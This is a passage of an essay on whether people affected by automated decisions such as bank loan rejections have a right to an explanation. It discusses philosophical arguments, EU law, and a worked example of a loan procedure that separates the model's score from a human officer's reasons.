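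On this view, people have a right to know the rules and the reasons for them, rather than the causal history of each decision. One of Vredenburgh's examples is Robodebt, the automated system the Australian government used to find overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half therefore appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and might receive a demand to repay benefits they had been entitled to. Once campaigners had published the method, people could show what was wrong with their own notices without an individual explanation. Vredenburgh would also give people free access to experts, similar to caseworkers in a welfare office, because nobody has time to learn the rules of every institution they deal with.

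Robodebt is a favourable case because the fault lay in a simple rule that someone had written. A neural network has no such rule to publish. Vredenburgh suggests using a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, but like other surrogates, this model may omit the consideration that decided a particular case. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems can be described only vaguely and rather inaccurately. If such a system distributes serious harms, or things people are entitled to, and people can't find out how to meet its requirements, the right to explanation rules it out. This could apply to the bank's network, since Vredenburgh discusses credit as an entitlement and notes that American lenders must give the main reasons for every refusal.

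In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) focuses less on the applicant than on the rest of the political community. AI lets a few people exercise power over many others. Lazar argues that using this power wisely is not enough to make it legitimate. The people who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it, and the rest of the community must be able to find out whether they meet both conditions. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of who they are. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you cannot tell whether they have any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

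Explanations of this kind go mainly to the public, and they can describe a whole system, including its rules, the data its developers used and who chose the threshold. Lazar also suggests that a person often has no valid complaint about a decision that was right on its merits, although the public does if nobody authorised the people who made it. A bank could therefore satisfy Lazar without telling an applicant anything about their own application. The argument is also weaker for one bank among many than for a government, because an applicant can go to another bank that uses a different model. This difference largely disappears if most banks buy the same model.

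Karlan and Kugelberg reply to this literature in *No right to an explanation* (2025). According to an announcement by the philosophy research group MINT, they argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The last objection partly applies to the arguments just described. The student needs a guide, the welfare claimant needs the general method, and the public needs an account of who decided what, but none of them needs an explanation of every output.

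### Contesting a decision

The best argument for explaining individual decisions is that people have to be able to correct them. Buijsman points out that an applicant may object to a bank's rejection because the data was wrong or incomplete, or because the reasoning was bad. Seeing which data the bank used is often enough to find errors or gaps in it. But an applicant who wants to dispute the reasoning has to know what it was. For example, an applicant who took parental leave may not think to mention it unless they learn that the resulting employment gap lowered their score.

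A result given without reasons is difficult to contest. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, although he was qualified. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint against the companies. Most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer in the family and would not have known that a red score could be grounds for a complaint.

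Another remedy for GOV-1's applicants is a fresh decision by someone who doesn't use the system. This can correct a mistake even if nobody finds out how it arose, so contesting a decision doesn't always require an explanation. But if nobody has corrected the file, the second decision-maker will read the same wrong figures. A fresh decision also doesn't help the next applicant who took parental leave. As Buijsman says, an institution that wants to stop a mistake from recurring usually has to find out why it happened.

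### What the law gives the applicant

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The right is aimed at decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Vaassen therefore worried in 2022 that an institution could avoid it by giving a person a minimal role in the process.

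Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have since strengthened the right. In a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, having a loan officer who accepts almost every rejection the model proposes probably doesn't exempt the bank from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

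In the second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be intelligible, so an algorithm or a complicated formula is not enough. But it may be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority reviews the information and decides how much the customer may see.

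Our applicant could therefore probably get a statement such as "With half the debt, you would have scored 0.6". Like other counterfactuals, this statement is easy to check and helps the applicant plan, but it doesn't show whether the postcode also mattered. The judgment leaves open what a bank must do if nobody can say which principles its network applies.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right that was not in the draft Vaassen criticised. It covers most stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring. If a bank bases a decision on such a system's output, the applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it doesn't have to be fully automated. The right applies only where other EU law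 doesn't already provide it.

The "main elements of the decision" could mean the features that lowered the model's score, or the bank's own grounds for turning the applicant down. If they mean the bank's grounds, the bank could comply without explaining its model.

### Giving the applicant something else

Instead of explaining individual outputs, an institution can publish how the system was meant to work and how well it does. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò called this "design publicity" in 2021. As Buijsman describes such proposals, the institution states the system's goal, how developers turned it into something a model can optimise, and how well the model achieves it, including any biases. The bank might state that the model predicts whether a borrower will repay in full, and publish its error rates by age group. If the model was often wrong about young people, an applicant could argue that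 the bank should not use it. But the applicant could not find out whether the model was wrong in their own case, or what to change before applying again.

The bank could also justify each rejection by ordinary lending standards, whatever produced it. *Justifiability and AI* compares this to how American appeal courts work. An appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the judgment are sound, not what really moved the trial judge, who may have been too sympathetic to the police. The paper applies the same test to a queue for kidney transplants. Suppose an algorithm places 50 white patients, all aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, ahead of 50 Black patients, all aged 21 to 30 and in good health. The patient in 57th place, who is Black, doesn't need to know how the algorithm works to see that this order would be very hard to justify.

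A rejected applicant can do more with a justification than with error rates. If the bank writes that it doesn't lend to people who spend more than 40% of their income on debt payments, the applicant can check the figure and dispute the limit. But a justification, like an unfaithful explanation, may not show them what to change, and it can hide an unacceptable reason behind an acceptable one.

Two of the paper's examples suggest that hidden reasons are a serious problem. The paper concedes in a footnote that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, so a judge's real reasons matter if they are bad enough. Racial discrimination is surely bad enough too. The other example is a simple and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that worsens the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. It is meant to show that understanding a system can destroy trust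 in it. But the hospital could probably justify a driver's low place in the queue on medical grounds, and then only an explanation would reveal that the car had counted.

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, go further and argue that explaining a model's outputs to the people affected may do more harm than good. They ask why the law so often makes decision-makers give reasons, and find four purposes:

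- **Better decisions:** people who expect to defend a decision take more care over it.
- **Due process:** someone who knows the reasons for a decision can challenge it.
- **Human agency:** giving reasons treats the person affected as someone who can understand and criticise them, and the decision-maker as someone who acts for reasons.
- **Authority:** people accept a decision more readily when it comes with reasons.

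An explanation tool can't serve the first purpose, because the prospect of having its output explained can't make a model more careful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that current tools also fail to support a challenge, since they give experts only clues to follow up and applicants charts they can't read. They doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's agency. But they think explanations serve the last purpose too well. They cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with a justification, even an empty one. An unreliable explanation might therefore persuade an applicant to accept a rejection they ought to contest.

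This is a good argument against sending rejected applicants a chart of feature attributions. It is weaker against the kind of statement the Court of Justice described, which an applicant can understand and a court can check. The point about better decisions also assumes that no person makes the decision. If a loan officer has to decide and then write down the reasons, that duty can improve the officer's decisions as it would anyone else's.

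### Keeping the output out of the decision

Buijsman proposes an arrangement of this kind. Like Robbins, Buijsman thinks that the decision is what has to be explained, and that a person can fully explain a decision if the system's output was not one of the reasons for it. A loan officer who approves a rejection proposed by the system can't do this, because the output and the decision have the same content. Buijsman therefore recommends using the AI for a different task, and gives three examples.

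In the first, a tool developed by Zhang and colleagues (2024) helps doctors who suspect sepsis. It uses the patient's record to suggest hypotheses and the further tests that would reduce the uncertainty most. A doctor decides which tests to order and makes the diagnosis from the results. If the patient or a colleague asks for the reasons, the doctor can cite those results without mentioning the tool. The separation is less clean than Buijsman suggests, because the tool also displays a forecast of the patient's sepsis risk. Even without the forecast, the tool would influence which evidence the doctor gathers. If it fails to suggest a test that would have revealed a different illness, the doctor's explanation of the diagnosis may be honest, but nobody will notice that this evidence is missing.

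The second example is a breast-screening trial in Stockholm, which Dembrower and colleagues reported in 2023. Two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back for further tests. Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could compare how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found:

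| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| **Two radiologists** | 250 |
| **One radiologist and the AI** | 261 |
| **The AI by itself** | 246 |
| **Two radiologists and the AI** | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI would therefore have found slightly more cancers, with one fewer radiologist reading each mammogram. The AI and the radiologists also did not always flag the same cancers. Of the 269 cancers, 19 were flagged by neither radiologist and 8 were flagged only by the second radiologist.

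Nobody can tell a woman why the AI flagged her mammogram when the radiologists did not. This matters less than it would for a loan decision, because further tests establish whether she has cancer, and her doctor can explain those tests. The AI also can't influence a radiologist who reads the mammogram without seeing its output, although in the larger Swedish trial the radiologists saw its scores and marks. But if neither the AI nor the radiologists flag a woman's mammogram, she goes home without further tests, and the AI's output is part of that decision.

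The third example comes from a 2019 paper by Zerilli and colleagues. A health insurer uses an AI system to score claims, pays the high-scoring ones automatically, and regularly checks a sample of them. The other claims go to employees, who don't see the scores and are told only that these cases are complicated and need a person's attention. They approve many of these claims, and an employee who rejects one can tell the claimant why. Buijsman thinks that the automatic payments need no explanation, because nobody contests a paid claim, and that the system's reliability is enough to justify them.

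### A new procedure for loans

The bank could copy the insurer:

1. The model scores every application. If the score is high enough, the bank makes the loan after a few simple checks, such as whether the payslip matches the stated income.
2. All other applications go to a loan officer, who sees the file but not the score.
3. The officer asks the applicant about anything unclear, decides by the bank's published lending standards and writes down the reasons.
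4. A rejected applicant receives these reasons, and can correct the file or dispute the reasoning before a different officer.

The applicant with the employment gap is now much better off. The officer can ask about the gap and learn that it was parental leave. If the officer still rejects the application, the applicant can find out why.

We can use the earlier figures to work out the effect on accuracy. Out of 1,000 applicants, 900 would repay. The model correctly classifies 95% of those who would repay and 95% of those who would default. The officers correctly classify 80% of each group, and their errors are independent of the model's. The model approves 860 applications and sends the other 140 to the officers, who approve 55.

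| | Good borrowers rejected | Defaulters approved | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officers decide everything** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Model decides everything** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **New procedure** | 9 | 24 | 33 |

The new procedure makes the fewest errors, but it is not the most profitable if, as before, a repaid loan earns the bank €1,000 and a default costs it €5,000. Compared with letting the model decide everything, the bank makes 36 more good loans, which earn €36,000, and 19 more bad ones, which cost €95,000. It therefore earns €59,000 less per 1,000 applications, before paying the officers. It earns less because the officers ignore the score, which is good evidence about who will repay. Ignoring the score also lets them explain their decisions without it. The bank could reduce the loss by training officers better or giving them more time to check files, but it may have to accept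 some loss to be able to explain its rejections.

The model can also still affect the officer's decision. Only 45 of the 140 applicants who reach an officer would repay, or 32%, compared with 90% of all applicants. An officer who knows how the procedure works has a reason to distrust every file, even without seeing a score. Calling the cases "complicated" hides this from the officer, but it is slightly dishonest and unlikely to work for long. The bank could instead mix in some high-scoring applications at random. Adding 140 of them would double the officers' work and raise the share of applicants who would repay to about 66%. The bank would have to make these extra loans whatever the officer decided, because otherwise some people would lose a loan that the model had already approved.

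A more serious problem is that the model decides who has to face an officer. Imagine two groups of applicants who would all repay. The model approves 95% of one group but only 80% of the other, perhaps because of their postcodes, and refers the rest to officers. If the officers approve 80% of the applicants they see from either group, the bank rejects 1% of the first group and 4% of the second. People in the second group are four times as likely to be rejected, even though the officers treat every file alike and give honest reasons.

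An applicant might well want to contest someone else's approval, though Buijsman is right that nobody contests their own. Suppose an officer turns down an applicant because debt payments take up 45% of their income and the limit is 40%. The applicant then learns that a neighbour with the same percentage got a loan automatically. The officer's reasons explain the refusal, but not why the neighbour never had to see an officer. An auditor can discover that the model refers one group more often than another, and the bank can then change the model or the threshold, but an individual applicant still can't find out why the model referred them.

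The procedure may even weaken the applicant's legal position. The rejection is no longer fully automated, and the officer doesn't use the score, so the bank could argue that neither Article 15 of the GDPR nor Article 86 of the AI Act entitles the applicant to information about the model. A court might not agree, because the applicant would not have been rejected without the low score. The bank could avoid the dispute by telling every rejected applicant about the model's part in the procedure and offering to show how different data would have changed the score.

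### Who carries the blame

In 2022 Ben Green published a study of 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, which fits the experiments on how people use an AI's advice. Worse, the policies make it easier to adopt bad systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer when anyone objects. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's statement that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

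Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the reviewer to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show that one is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The reviewer can also suffer from such arrangements. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the system, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was shut,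 because the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. The loan officer in the bank's original process is in a similar position, since the officer signs every rejection but can't find out what led to any of them.

*Humanwashing* is about the misleading use of the phrase "human in the loop". Wilson and colleagues coined the title by analogy with "greenwashing". They trace the phrase to engineering, where an automatic controller reads sensors and sends commands back to a machine, and a person can supervise this loop. Most systems that help make decisions contain no such loop, so the phrase reassures people without describing what the person does. Companies also have a legal incentive to use it, because some of the GDPR's protections apply only to fully automated decisions. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to ask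 what the person can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in makes any difference.

The new loan procedure does fairly well on these questions, at least on paper. The officer sees the whole file, talks to the applicant and makes the decision, so it is fair to hold the officer responsible for a careless rejection. But the officers make 28 of the procedure's 33 errors, because the model handles the applications it scores with high confidence and passes the rest to them. The officers are wrong about 20% of their files, while fewer than 1% of the loans that the model approves go bad. A manager who compares those two figures may blame the officers for a difference that comes largely from how the bank divides the work.

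The bank also has a financial reason to undermine its own procedure. Only about 65% of the referred applicants whom the officers approve repay, below the 83% that the bank needs to break even. Unless the officers get better at their job, the bank would be €59,000 better off if they rejected every referred applicant. It could bring this about without ordering it. If it reprimanded officers for every default, and never for turning down a good borrower, they would soon learn to reject almost every file. The model would then be making the decisions again and the officers would be writing reasons for them, though the bank could still truthfully say that a person had reviewed every rejection.

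A regulator could detect this by making the bank publish what share of referred applications its officers approve. In the example it should be about 39%, and a figure close to zero would mean that the review was a formality. Green's approach would require evidence before the bank starts, such as a trial in which the bank lends to some referred applicants at random and checks whether the officers could tell which would repay. The regulator should also check which applicants the model refers. If the model refers people because of where they live, the officer can do nothing about it, and the managers who chose the model and its threshold should be accountable.
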